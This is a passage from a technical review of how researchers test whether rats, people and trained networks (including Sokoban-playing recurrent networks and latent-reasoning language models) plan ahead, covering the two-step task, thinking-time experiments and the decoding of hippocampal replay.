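Kool and colleagues varied the learning rate and the randomness of choice over a wide range, ran 1,000 simulations, and found no combination of these settings in which more planning brought more reward. Nor did more planning bring more reward in a later variant by Dezfouli and Balleine. The task can still measure how much a subject plans, because the two strategies produce different patterns of staying and switching. But subjects who can plan have little reason to do so. When Kool and colleagues built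 a version in which planning brought more reward, people planned more.

The problem is worse for a network, because training strengthens only what earns reward. If a network learned the original task and showed no planning, that would be very weak evidence that such networks cannot plan.

### How a fixed rule can pass for a plan

The obvious remedy is to make choosing the better button more worthwhile. Akam and colleagues simulated a *reduced task* that does this, partly because animals tend to give up on a demanding strategy that brings little benefit. They raised the probability of common transitions to 80% and left only one option in each room. One room gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

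The model-free learner's stay probabilities now showed the same interaction as the planner's. This came from the learner's preference before the trial, not from its updating, which ignored transitions. When the learner strongly prefers one button, that button is usually the right one, and it will probably press it again whatever happens. If it presses the wrong button, its preference was usually weak, so it may well switch.

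The kind of trial that follows depends on which button the learner pressed. Suppose the blue room is the rich one. After the blue button, the probability of a rare transition and a reward is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. After the green button it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because the rare transition leads to the rich room. So a rewarded rare transition is more likely after a wrong press, which the learner was less likely to repeat anyway. For rewarded common transitions the odds are reversed, with a probability of 0.64 after the right button and 0.16 after the wrong one. Sorting trials by transition and reward therefore partly sorts them by how strong the learner's preference already was.

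The usual analysis is a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of the last trial raises or lowers the chance of staying. Adding a feature for whether the last press was correct can correct for the false interaction. Akam and colleagues confirmed that this eliminated the interaction for the model-free learner and shrank the planner's by about a third. When the rewards drift instead of switching, the added feature also has to record how much better the correct button was. In the original task, the false effect is so small that Akam and colleagues do not think it undermines the published results on people.

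The correction doesn't help against a learner that uses the last reward as a cue. Such a learner needs only four rules:

- after a reward in the green room, press green
- after a reward in the blue room, press blue
- after no reward in the green room, press blue
- after no reward in the blue room, press green

These rules produce exactly the stay probabilities in the planner's column of the table. A model-free learner can acquire them by treating the last trial's result as part of its current situation and storing a value for each button in each of the four situations. It then has nothing to relearn when the rooms trade places. In the reduced task, this "reward-as-cue" strategy also earned more than ordinary model-free learning, so a subject with enough practice has a reason to learn it.

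An investigator can detect the imitation by testing whether choices depend on trials before the most recent one. A planner's choice depends on several past trials, whose influence fades gradually, while the four rules depend only on the last trial.

The hardest imitator to catch uses its whole history. Akam and colleagues' "latent-state" agent assumes that the world is always in one of two hidden conditions, green rich or blue rich, and keeps a running estimate of which. If it starts undecided and finds a reward in the blue room, the probability that blue is rich becomes

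0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

It then allows for a 1-in-50 chance that the rooms have just traded places, which lowers the probability that blue is rich to about 0.79. A second reward in the blue room raises that probability to about 0.94. To choose, it usually follows a fixed rule of pressing blue if blue is probably rich.

This agent reasons quite well about the present, but it never predicts what pressing a button will do. Its rule "blue rich, press blue" works because the blue button usually leads to the blue room, a fact the agent doesn't represent. Its choices still look like the planner's in both the corrected analysis and the one that goes back several trials, and it earned about as much reward. Akam and colleagues compare it in this respect to the successor representation.

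They could tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices and seeing which model made those choices more probable. But they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials from each simulated agent, and they knew one of the fitted models was exactly right. A person typically does about 200 trials and may mix strategies.

The proposed controls have drawbacks. Experimenters can limit practice, since a subject needs to see the richer room change many times to learn the fixed rule, but then they get less data. They can look at neural activity instead of relying on behaviour. Or they can reverse the transitions too, so that sometimes the blue button usually leads to the green room. Then "blue rich, press blue" usually sends the agent to the wrong room, while a planner that keeps its transition estimates up to date presses green.

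The reversals make imitation harder but not impossible. There are now four hidden conditions, since either room can be the rich one under either arrangement of the buttons, and an agent could learn the right button for each. That is difficult if the agent has to infer the arrangement from scattered transitions. But *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), which trained an agent on a version with reversing transitions for 16,000 episodes of 100 trials, gave it an input that indicated the current arrangement. With that input, an agent that can tell which room is rich needs only a table with four entries.

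### How planning can pass for habit

Planning can also be mistaken for habit. Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that the apparently model-free part of people's behaviour comes from planning with ready-made sequences of actions. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain how this would work. A person might choose "green, then the left option" as a single sequence. The person presses green, reaches the blue room by a rare transition, takes the left option anyway and wins. If the person registers only that the sequence ended in money, they value it more and start the next trial by pressing green again. A model-free learner would also press green again, but this person chose by predicting the result of the whole sequence.

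The explanation depends on every win being alike. Morris and Cushman changed the rewards to a range from −5 to 5, which makes it awkward to think of outcomes as just "money" or "no money" and pushes people to track which option in which room gave which reward. A person who plans with packages then knows that the reward came from the blue room, and moves toward the blue button. Participants in this version showed clear signs of planned sequences but still showed the model-free pattern, so packaged actions explain only part of the apparent habit.

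A planner can also misunderstand the task. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that people who misunderstand the instructions may plan with a faulty model and so look as if they combine planning with habit. In one simulation, Akam and colleagues had a planner wrongly assume that the transitions keep changing, so it relied mostly on the latest one. When it pressed green, landed in the blue room and won, it then expected green to lead to blue and pressed green again. Reward by itself affected this agent's choices much more than the interaction between reward and transition did, although every choice came from a prediction.

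People who can plan may also not plan at all in this task. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Such patients often have trouble planning in everyday life. The study compared 30 of them with 19 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 20 healthy people of similar age, using a two-step task with 288 trials. All three groups chose the right first option more often than chance, and people tended to repeat a choice that had been rewarded. But the interaction that would indicate planning was not significant, even with the healthy group included, and it did not differ between the groups.

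All three groups had noticed the transitions, however. They took longer over their second choice after a rare transition, as people do when something surprises them. They had at least some of the knowledge a planner would need, but it had no detectable effect on what they chose next. Similarly, finding a transition model inside a network does not show that the network uses it to choose actions.

Most of the patients in the second experiment had already done the two-step task. They played four-in-a-row against computer opponents on a board of four by nine squares. Ten patients with ventromedial damage played clearly worse than both eight patients with other damage and 30 healthy people. Holton and colleagues fitted each person's moves with a model that builds a tree of future moves, starting with the most promising, and scores positions by simple features such as three pieces in a row. According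 to the fits, the ventromedial patients overlooked more of these features than either comparison group. They also searched less deeply than the patients with other damage, but not significantly less deeply than the healthy people.

So a missing interaction in the two-step task is poor evidence that someone can't plan. The older participants may have found planning not worth the effort there, or the two tasks may draw on different abilities. The board game is more sensitive, but its measure of depth comes from a model that assumes the player searches. Fitting that model to a network that plays from stored responses will still produce a depth. The measure is therefore useful for comparing people already known to look ahead, but it is weak evidence that a network does.

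### A network with the planner's pattern

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) gave the task to a small recurrent network with 48 memory units. At each step the network received its current observation, its last action and its last reward. They trained it with a model-free method for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The transition probabilities stayed at 80% and 20% throughout. One room gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these reward probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

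The network produced the planner's pattern almost perfectly, and so did seven other copies trained from different random starting points. Model-free training had in effect produced a second learning procedure, which ran on the network's activations and behaved quite differently from the procedure that trained it.

The pattern is much weaker as evidence of search. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) reported an earlier version of the experiment in *Learning to reinforcement learn* and, citing Akam and colleagues, warned that the pattern could be interpreted in other ways. Later work has not always repeated this warning. *Been There, Done That* (2018) describes the same experiment as showing that the network "learned to execute" model-based control.

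The 2018 version has almost every feature that favours a latent-state strategy. The transitions never change, there are only two reward conditions, and the network trained for a million trials, compared with about 200 for a person. The right button leads to reward 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time and the wrong one 26%, so training strongly reinforces any strategy that tracks which room is rich, and the network then needs only a fixed rule linking that room to a button.

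Wang and colleagues showed that the network's choices depended on several past trials. This excludes the four rules based on the last reward, but not the latent-state agent, whose choices depend on past trials in the same way.

They also compared the network's *reward prediction errors*, the gaps between the reward it expected and what it then got or came to expect, with those of a planning algorithm. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's, and the distinctive part of a model-free learner's errors accounted for almost none. Both planning and latent-state tracking predict this close agreement, because the planning algorithm used for comparison also kept track of which room was rich. Suppose the planner is 90% sure that the blue room is rich and has just entered it. It expects a reward with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and so does a latent-state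 agent with the same belief. Before the button press, too, the value that a latent-state agent has learned to attach to its belief over long training can match the value a planner computes.

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, tried to distinguish the two explanations. They trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several families of models to the networks' action probabilities. These probabilities contain much more information than the choices, and an experimenter can read them directly from a network but not from a rat. Planning models and latent-state models both fitted well overall, but only the latent-state model gave probabilities consistent with the networks' own on a trial-by-trial basis. With more training, the networks' activity also moved closer to a latent-state form. It grouped by the room just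 visited and whether that room had given a reward, and the position within a group roughly matched the probability of each action.

These were not Wang and colleagues' own networks, and the result comes from a conference abstract with few details. It is still the most direct evidence on the question. Together with the design of the task, it makes a latent-state strategy the better explanation of what Wang's network does. In such a strategy, the network infers something about its present situation and responds well to it. The data can be explained without assuming that the network predicts which room a button leads to.

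Reversing the buttons on the frozen network would not distinguish a fixed rule from planning. A network with a fixed rule would fail, but so would a planner that had stored the transition probabilities in its weights, because training never gave it a reason to update them. A better experiment would let both the buttons and the rich room switch during training, but leave out one of the four combinations. For example, the buttons might be reversed only while the green room is rich, so that the right button under reversal is always blue. The experimenter would then reverse the buttons while the blue room is rich. A network that had learned "reversed, press blue" would press blue, while one that worked out where each button leads would press green. Only the early choices would count, as in the maze tests.

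A network that passed would have combined two facts it had never encountered together, which is good evidence that it uses something like a transition model. Showing that it searches would still require evidence from its activity before the press.

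## Testing whether extra thinking time improves decisions

An agent that searches by checking routes one at a time needs four checks to cover a maze with four routes, and 64 to cover a maze with six two-way choices in a row. Suppose it normally has time for ten checks and the experimenter allows ten more. In the smallest maze, the extra time doesn't help, because the agent has already checked every route. In the larger maze, it doubles the share of routes checked, from 16% to 31%. In a maze with twenty two-way choices, which has about a million routes, it makes almost no difference. An agent that looks up a stored response should gain nothing from the extra time in any of the three mazes.

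If a network is searching, extra time should help it most on problems that are too hard to solve in its usual time but not far out of reach. An experimenter can test this without knowing what any of the network's activations mean.

### Pauses at the choice point

Rats sometimes seem to take extra time of their own accord. Tolman trained rats to choose between a black door, which led to a reward, and a white door, which led to an empty room. As *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes, the rats moved their heads from one door to the other, as if considering which to choose. Tolman called this *vicarious trial and error*. The rats did it more often when learning began and less often once their performance stabilised.

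Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, measured vicarious trial and error, in which a rat pauses and turns its head at a choice point, in a maze version of the two-step task. Seven rats ran 26,481 laps, each with two left-or-right choices. At the first choice point, scores for pausing and head-turning fell into two distinct groups, so most laps could be classed as having the behaviour or not. It was most common in the first ten or so laps of a session, and it declined as a rat repeated the same choices and its path became more uniform. At the second choice point, repetition made no difference, but head-turning increased after a rare transition brought the rat somewhere unexpected. This is roughly what a rat would do if it searched only when it had no ready answer.

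People behave similarly in virtual mazes. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that they pause longer and turn farther when an offer is barely worth accepting. *Flexible decision-making is related to strategy learning, vicarious trial and error* reports that trials with such pauses, known as vicarious trial and error, were far more likely to end in a correct choice.

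But the animal decides when to pause. It may pause on the trials when it is paying attention, and choose better because of the attention rather than the pause. It may also see something useful when it turns its head. With a network, the experimenter can impose the pause and keep the input the same throughout.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

Sokoban is a puzzle played on a grid. The player walks in four directions, pushes a box by walking into it, and has to get every box onto a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in this research have four boxes on a 10 × 10 board with walls around the edge.

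In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), to play Sokoban. The network keeps separate memory activations for each square of the board, and each layer updates a square's memory using the squares around it. The best-studied version runs three layers three times before every move, and its memory carries over to the next move. The training was model-free and nothing in the design prescribed a search, yet the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

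Guez and colleagues tested whether the network behaved as a planner should, without examining its internal mechanism. In one test, they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so it received the same image each time. Each step ran the layers three more times without adding any information. On medium-difficulty levels, the success rate rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and found a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, with a slight decline beyond 16.

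The medium levels favour this kind of network because of how Guez and colleagues selected them. They kept only levels that a smaller DRC failed in ten attempts with its memory wiped at every step. Carrying a computation from one move to the next helps on a disproportionate share of these levels, so the gain on ordinary levels may well be smaller.

Which levels improve is more informative than the average gain. Levels that needed more thinking time tended to have longer optimal solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues also examined levels that the network solved only when given six extra thinking steps. Without those steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one example, it moved a box slightly, then blocked a second box while taking a third to its target. With the extra thinking steps, it dealt with the third box first, which left room for the others.

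### Walking in circles

The network receives a penalty of 0.1 for every move, yet it sometimes walks in a loop and returns to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of which began in the first five moves. They suspected that the network had learned to walk in loops to get more computation. The penalty for a few extra moves is small compared with the reward of 10 for finishing the level, which a bad push can forfeit.

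Forcing the network to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. A second test replaced loops one by one. Whenever the network was about to walk a loop of N moves, it was made to stand still for N steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 moves, which is the median length of a whole solution in the easiest training set. So most loops seem to help by giving the network more time to compute, and neither the walking nor the changing view seems to matter much.

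In another experiment, researchers retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. As the penalty for standing still fell, the network stood still more often, but the total number of idle steps, including both circling and standing still, stayed about the same. If the network had been circling because it kept misjudging its route, there would have been no reason for standing still to replace circling.

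They also used a probe to read the network's planned box movements, and scored how well these matched what it later did. On hard levels, the score was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at comparable times in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and 0.60 elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than the substitutions, because a poor plan has more room to improve and the comparison matched steps by their time in the level, not by the quality of the plan.

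The network could behave this way without separately computing whether to pause. A probe trained to detect whether the network was in a loop did only modestly better than always predicting a loop. Training may have made the network less likely to push anything while its plan was poor.

### What else the extra steps could be doing

Extra steps may help only by letting the network take in more of the board. Each layer of a DRC processes a small neighbourhood, so detailed information about a wall takes several updates to reach distant squares. A stored rule might then be enough to pick the move. To test this, an experimenter could show the same walls and boxes during the thinking steps but put the targets elsewhere, then move them to their proper places when play begins. The network would have had time to take in the layout but not to plan for the right targets. If most of the gain remained,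 better perception would be the likely cause. If the gain disappeared, the experimenter would still have to check whether a leftover plan for the wrong targets was interfering.

The network's memory also starts out empty, so its first few outputs may be poor until the activations reach their usual range. Thinking steps in the middle of a level control for this *settling*, because the network has already been running for some time. The loop substitutions partly do this, but many loops start early, so a cleaner test would use only late ones. Settling also doesn't obviously explain why thinking steps help more on levels with long solutions.

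The hardest alternative to exclude is gradual refinement of a single answer. The network may draft one plan, then extend and correct it with every update, without ever comparing it with another. Taufeeque and colleagues lean toward this view, though with low confidence. If the network is refining one plan, it should need more time when the solution is longer, whereas if it is searching, it should need more time when there are more alternatives to eliminate. They compared the thinking time each level needed with the number of positions examined by A\*, a standard hand-written search program. Thinking time was clearly related to solution length, but at best weakly related to the number of positions A\* examined. That favours refinement, or a search that uses very different rules of thumb from A\*.

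A controlled test varies the length of the plan and the number of choices separately. A long corridor with one way through requires a long plan but little comparison between options, while a small open board with several plausible first pushes requires a short plan but more comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues built long zig-zag levels for a modified DRC that accepts larger boards. The network solved levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. If extra time also helped on the small open boards, that would favour search, but a network that just repairs its plan each time it finds an obstacle might also improve. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque's team therefore went on to decode the plans inside the network.

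### A network that can choose to think

It helps to try the test on a network known to plan. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built one in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. They gave a recurrent network the ability to imagine routes and let training determine when to use it.

The task takes place in a 4 × 4 maze whose opposite edges connect, so a player who leaves on the right comes back on the left. Each 20-second episode has new walls and a new hidden goal. Each time the player reaches the goal, it restarts from a random square, and it has to return to the goal as many times as possible before time runs out.

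The network has 100 recurrent units, and at each step it can move or perform a *rollout*. In a rollout, it samples an action from its policy, predicts the resulting square with a learned model of the maze, and repeats this until it reaches the imagined goal or has made eight imagined moves. The network then receives the imagined moves as input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal. A real move takes 400 milliseconds of the episode and a rollout takes 120, so rollouts leave less time for collecting rewards. Jensen and colleagues chose these durations but did not specify when the network should perform a rollout.

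After eight million training episodes, about 30% of the network's steps were rollouts. To test whether rollouts helped, the team froze the weights, waited until the network had found the goal once, and forced it to perform a set number of rollouts before it set off again. The more rollouts it performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed to get back to the goal.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the rollout's result disconnected from the network. The recurrent units ran for just as many steps, but the benefit was much smaller. The Sokoban experiments lack this control, which separates the benefit of the rollout's information from the benefit of running more steps. The researchers could run the control only because they had built the rollout themselves and knew which input to cut. In a DRC, somebody would first have to find the equivalent input.

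The network also collected fewer rewards when the team shuffled the timing of the rollouts without changing their number. A rollout that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the first imagined move, and one that missed made it less likely. The team compared both kinds from the same state, so the difference came from the result of the rollout. The network thus generates candidates, predicts their results and evaluates them, but it probably doesn't compare them all at the end. Jensen and colleagues expect that each rollout adjusts the policy that generates the next one, though they did not test whether the network can remember several at once.

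The researchers also asked 94 people to play the game online. They estimated thinking time by subtracting each person's delay in seeing and responding, which they measured in episodes that displayed the best path. People thought longer when they were farther from the goal and before the first move of each return trip, and the network performed more rollouts in the same situations. When the network followed a person's exact moves, its probability of choosing a rollout had a correlation of 0.19 with that person's thinking time. Distance to the goal alone had a stronger correlation, 0.27, and the network's correlation fell to 0.07 after the researchers controlled for distance. The match is real but small, and many other models in which distant goals take more thought would predict most of it.

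The comparison with rats used existing recordings from the hippocampus, where brief bursts of activity called replay trace paths through a maze that the rat isn't walking at that moment. Like the network's rollouts, the replayed paths crossed walls less often than chance would predict and passed through the goal more often. Rats were also more likely to take the first step of a replayed path if that path reached the goal, except on trips where they didn't know where the food was. When several replays occurred in a row, the later ones reached the goal more often. The team could show that rollouts caused the change in the network's policy, but in the rats, an existing intention to head toward the goal may have produced both the replay and the step. Researchers still disagree about what replay does.

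Networks of every size performed fewer rollouts as training went on, and smaller networks often performed more than larger ones. A network with enough training or capacity has less need to plan. Testing only the final network could therefore miss a search that was important earlier in training.

### Language models that reason in hidden states

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering. A *latent-reasoning* model instead feeds its last layer's activations back in as the next input, so each thinking step is one more pass through the network. A common test problem lists statements such as "every A is a B" and "every B is a C", then asks which of two things a given A must also be. To answer properly, a model has to follow a chain of these statements among others that don't lead to the answer.

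Early work on Coconut, a method for training such models, reported signs of a *breadth-first search*, which follows all branches one link at a time. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same signs in a comparison model that had thinking positions but did not feed its activations back. They also found that removing the thinking steps from the Coconut model barely changed accuracy on the chain problems, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but cut accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%.

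Training history also seems to matter. In *The Illusion of Superposition*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) fine-tuned four existing pretrained models for latent reasoning and found that none lost more than one percentage point without its thinking steps. Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task did need the steps, and a two-layer model fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them. Part of this drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since a model that has always had thinking steps may fail without them for reasons unrelated to search.

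*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, September 2026) reported much better evidence. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a small four-layer model from scratch. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and one had six blank "pause" positions before the answer. The other two had six latent steps, and in one of these, the *bottleneck* model, the answer could draw only on the latent states, not on the original problem. All five were trained on chains of three to six links and then tested on chains of seven to twelve. The two latent models did best on the longer chains, and the model that wrote out its reasoning did worst.

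The non-latent models had learned shortcuts. In the training problems, fewer statements tended to point to the correct answer than to the wrong one. Cheng and Zhang reversed this pattern by redirecting irrelevant statements, which strongly affected the direct and pause models but affected the latent ones much less.

To find out what the latent steps contributed, the researchers made pairs of problems that differed in two links at a chosen depth, which switched the correct answer. They then copied the latent state at one step from one problem into the other. If each step carries the search further along the chain, a difference near the start should affect the copied state at early steps, and a difference near the end should affect it only at later steps. This pattern was clear in the bottleneck model, less clear in the other latent model, and absent in the pause model.

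Cheng and Zhang also traced the bottleneck model's repeated computation to eight of its 20 components. One looks up which items follow from those already reached, and another helps add the results to the state for the next step. Several components then match the reached items against the two possible answers. With only these eight working normally, the model gave the same answer as the full model on 90.9% of longer problems, compared with 55.8% for eight random components. This is good evidence of a search that follows several branches at once, although the search only checks which answer is reachable and doesn't rank routes by value. The evidence also comes from a very small model on an artificial task.

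Extra time did not noticeably improve the same bottleneck model's accuracy, which was about the same with five, six or seven latent steps. A single step can cover more than one link, so five steps may already have been enough, as ten checks were enough in the small maze.

### Networks with a fixed number of layers

Extra thinking time cannot change the output of some networks. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a *ResNet*, which passes each image of the Sokoban board through its layers once and keeps no memory. If it receives the same image ten times, it gives the same output each time. Yet a probe could predict future box movements from its activations about as well as from the DRC's, and the plan became more accurate from the early to the middle layers.

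A deep network without recurrence could carry out one stage of a search in each layer. Guez and colleagues note that such a network can in principle repeat a procedure within a single move, but it can't save the partial result for the next move. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied has the same limitation. An ordinary language model also has it while producing a single word, but the model can carry results forward in the text it writes.

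An experimenter could instead train versions with more layers, but extra layers also let a network store more learned responses. Guez and colleagues compared a DRC with nine different layers, run once per move, to one with three layers run three times. Both applied nine layers per move, but the nine-layer version did slightly better on medium levels, solving 94% against 91.5%. Reading a provisional move from each layer of one trained network avoids the problem of added storage, because the weights stay the same. If the network searches layer by layer, the right move should emerge later on problems that need a deeper search. However, the readout has to work equally well at every layer, or a move that was already fixed in an earlier layer may seem to emerge late.

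## How hippocampal replay is decoded and how decoding misleads

Behaviour and timing can suggest that an animal or a network works something out before it acts, but finding out what it works out requires reading its internal activity. Neuroscientists have long done this in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory and navigation depend on. They have learned that a decoder can easily produce a convincing path from activity that contains none.

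### Place cells, replay and theta sweeps

A *place cell* is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mostly when the animal is in one particular area, the cell's *place field*. A rat running down a track crosses one field after another, so its place cells fire in a regular order. When the rat stops to eat or rest, its hippocampus produces *sharp-wave ripples*, bursts of fast electrical oscillation. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reports that ripples last 40 to 120 milliseconds and oscillate at 140 to 250 cycles per second. During ripples, place cells often fire again in the order they followed on the track, which is called *replay*. A replay event usually lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and covers the path about 20 times as fast as the rat did.

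Some hippocampal replay sequences run backward, and some trace a path in an enclosure other than the one the animal is in, even though the word "replay" suggests a recording played back. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, keeps the name for convenience but complains that it fails to capture this variety.

Another kind of sequence occurs while a rat is moving, when a slower rhythm called theta runs through its hippocampus at about eight cycles per second. *Neuronal sequences during theta rely on behavior-dependent spatial maps* describes how cells fire in a *theta sequence* within each cycle, starting with those whose fields are just behind the rat and moving to those whose fields are farther ahead.

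When a rat approaches a fork, successive sweeps can alternate between the two arms. The rat may be using the sweeps to compare the arms, but the alternation is weak evidence of this because it also happens where there is no fork. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found it in 16 rats looking for scattered food in an open box. The sweeps pointed about 24 degrees to one side of the head, then to the other. The directions alternated in 80% of all sets of three successive sweeps, compared with 61% when the researchers shuffled them. The sweeps also reached places the rats could never enter, and they continued during REM sleep.

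### From spikes to positions

To decode replay, researchers first measure each cell's *firing map* while the rat runs. They count the cell's spikes at each position and divide by the time the rat spent there. They then cut the activity from a pause into windows of 10 or 20 milliseconds and ask, for each window, which position best explains the spikes. The standard decoder answers with Bayes' rule:

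P(x | n) ∝ P(x) ∏ f_i(x)^{n_i} exp(−τ Σ f_i(x))

x is a position on the track, and n is the list of spike counts in the window, with n_i for cell i. P(x | n) is the probability of position x given those spikes. P(x) is the probability of x before looking at the spikes, which researchers usually set equal for all positions. The firing map f_i(x) gives cell i's average rate at x in spikes per second, and τ is the length of the window in seconds. The product ∏ and the sum Σ run over all the recorded cells. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

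The formula follows from two assumptions. One is that each cell fires at random around its average rate, so that its chance of producing n_i spikes at position x follows the Poisson distribution:

(τ f_i(x))^{n_i} exp(−τ f_i(x)) / n_i!

The other is that, at a given position, the cells fire independently, which lets the decoder multiply these probabilities. The factors τ^{n_i} and n_i! are the same for every position, so they cancel in the scaling.

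Take a track with two positions and two cells that have these rates, in spikes per second:

| | Left end | Right end |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Cell 2 | 5 | 30 |

The window is 20 milliseconds long, so τ is 0.02, and each end starts with a probability of 0.5. Suppose cell 1 fires once and cell 2 is silent. Then:

left: 0.5 × 20 × exp(−0.02 × 25) = 6.07

right: 0.5 × 5 × exp(−0.02 × 35) = 1.24

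Dividing each number by their sum gives the left end a probability of 83% and the right end 17%. If cell 2 fires once in the next window and cell 1 is silent, the same calculation gives the right end 83%. Together, the two windows look like a trip from left to right.

The absence of spikes is also evidence about position. If neither cell fires, the exponential terms still differ, and the left end gets 55% because the two cells are quieter there. Researchers therefore have to decide how to treat empty windows. van der Meer, Kemere and Diba note in *Progress and issues in second-order analysis of hippocampal replay* that published descriptions of methods often omit this choice.

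### From positions to a path

A real event might give ten time windows, each with a probability for every position on the track. Researchers use a score to decide whether these form a path. To compute one popular score, they try many straight lines through time and position and keep the one with the most probability close to it. This score favours replays that move at a constant speed. A second score, the *weighted correlation*, measures how consistently position changes with time, giving more weight to the more probable positions. A third doesn't use the decoder and instead compares the order of the spikes with the order of the place fields.

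Random activity sometimes scores high too, so researchers scramble the event hundreds of times and score each scrambled version. If the real event scores higher than 95% of them, they usually count it as replay. The result depends on what they scramble, because each kind of shuffle is a different model of activity without replay.

One common method shuffles the time windows. Suppose three cells fire one after another, each in a burst that fills two windows, and the decoded positions are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. These six windows can come in 90 distinct orders, and only two run straight along the track, one in each direction. The event therefore seems to have a 1-in-45 chance of arising by accident, well under 5%. But place cells naturally fire in bursts, so the shuffle should keep each burst whole and vary only the order of the bursts. Three bursts have six possible orders, two of which run straight,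 so the real chance is one in three.

Other shuffles have other weaknesses. Researchers can slide each cell's firing map along the track by a random distance, wrapping it around at the end. Some maps then have a field that begins at one end of the track and continues at the other, which real fields don't do. Researchers can also swap the cells' identities, pairing each cell's spikes with another cell's map. This destroys the order of firing, but it also changes which positions are represented by cells that fire together. An event with no sequence can then score higher than its shuffled versions because cells with neighbouring fields tend to fire together.

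Many researchers require a candidate replay event to score higher than several kinds of shuffled data. *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay* examined reports that place cells and grid cells in a neighbouring region replay the same path together. Adding a shuffle in time to the usual shuffle in space did the most to remove spurious findings.

Even then, researchers have many other settings to choose. In *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats*, an event counted as replay only if it beat two shuffles on two different scores, both scores exceeded 0.4, and the replay covered more than half of the flight path (more than 70% for one of the analyses). These requirements are sensible, but another laboratory could choose different ones and count a different set of events as replay.

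### Measuring the false alarms

Nobody has an independent record of what a rat's hippocampus was replaying. In *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024) built a partial substitute from recordings of five rats that each ran on two new tracks. A sequence detector first labelled each event as a replay of one track or the other. The team then ignored the order of the positions and summed the decoded probability for each track, using only cells with place fields on both tracks. If the detector finds real replays, the events it assigns to track 1 should also favour track 1 on this second measure.

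They also ran the detectors on events after swapping the cells' identities, so any detection was a false alarm. With the usual 5% threshold, a method using the weighted correlation and two shuffles had a false-alarm rate of 7.5% for pauses on the tracks and 8.7% for later rest and sleep. Across all the methods tested, the rate ranged from 2% to 18%. One of the worst methods compared the order of every spike with the order of the fields, so it counted each spike in a burst as separate evidence. Using only each cell's middle spike cut its rate from about 17% to between 5% and 6%.

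A lenient detector can easily be mistaken for a sensitive one. At a nominal 5% threshold, a method with one shuffle accepted about half of the candidate events from pauses on the tracks, while a method with two shuffles accepted 40%. After each threshold was tightened until the actual false-alarm rate was 5%, the one-shuffle method accepted 32% of the events and the two-shuffle method accepted 35%.

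Matching the rates makes the comparison fair, but Takigawa and colleagues point out that two methods can accept the same share of events and still differ in which ones they accept.

### When the marker is missing

Most studies run the decoder only on candidate events, usually moments with a strong ripple or a burst of firing across many cells. There is a good case for this in rest and sleep, where Takigawa and colleagues found that candidates with weak ripples were indistinguishable from chance. During pauses on the track, however, even events with weak ripples distinguished between the two tracks.

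In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) detected replays without requiring a ripple or a burst of activity. They used recordings from three rats that searched for chocolate in a square arena with movable barriers, with an average of 182 place cells per session. They looked for stretches of at least 100 milliseconds in which the decoded position changed smoothly and over a large enough distance, then tested these stretches against a shuffle of the cells. About 20% of the replays detected while the rats were eating had neither a ripple nor a burst, even after the researchers checked for ripples picked up by only some electrodes.

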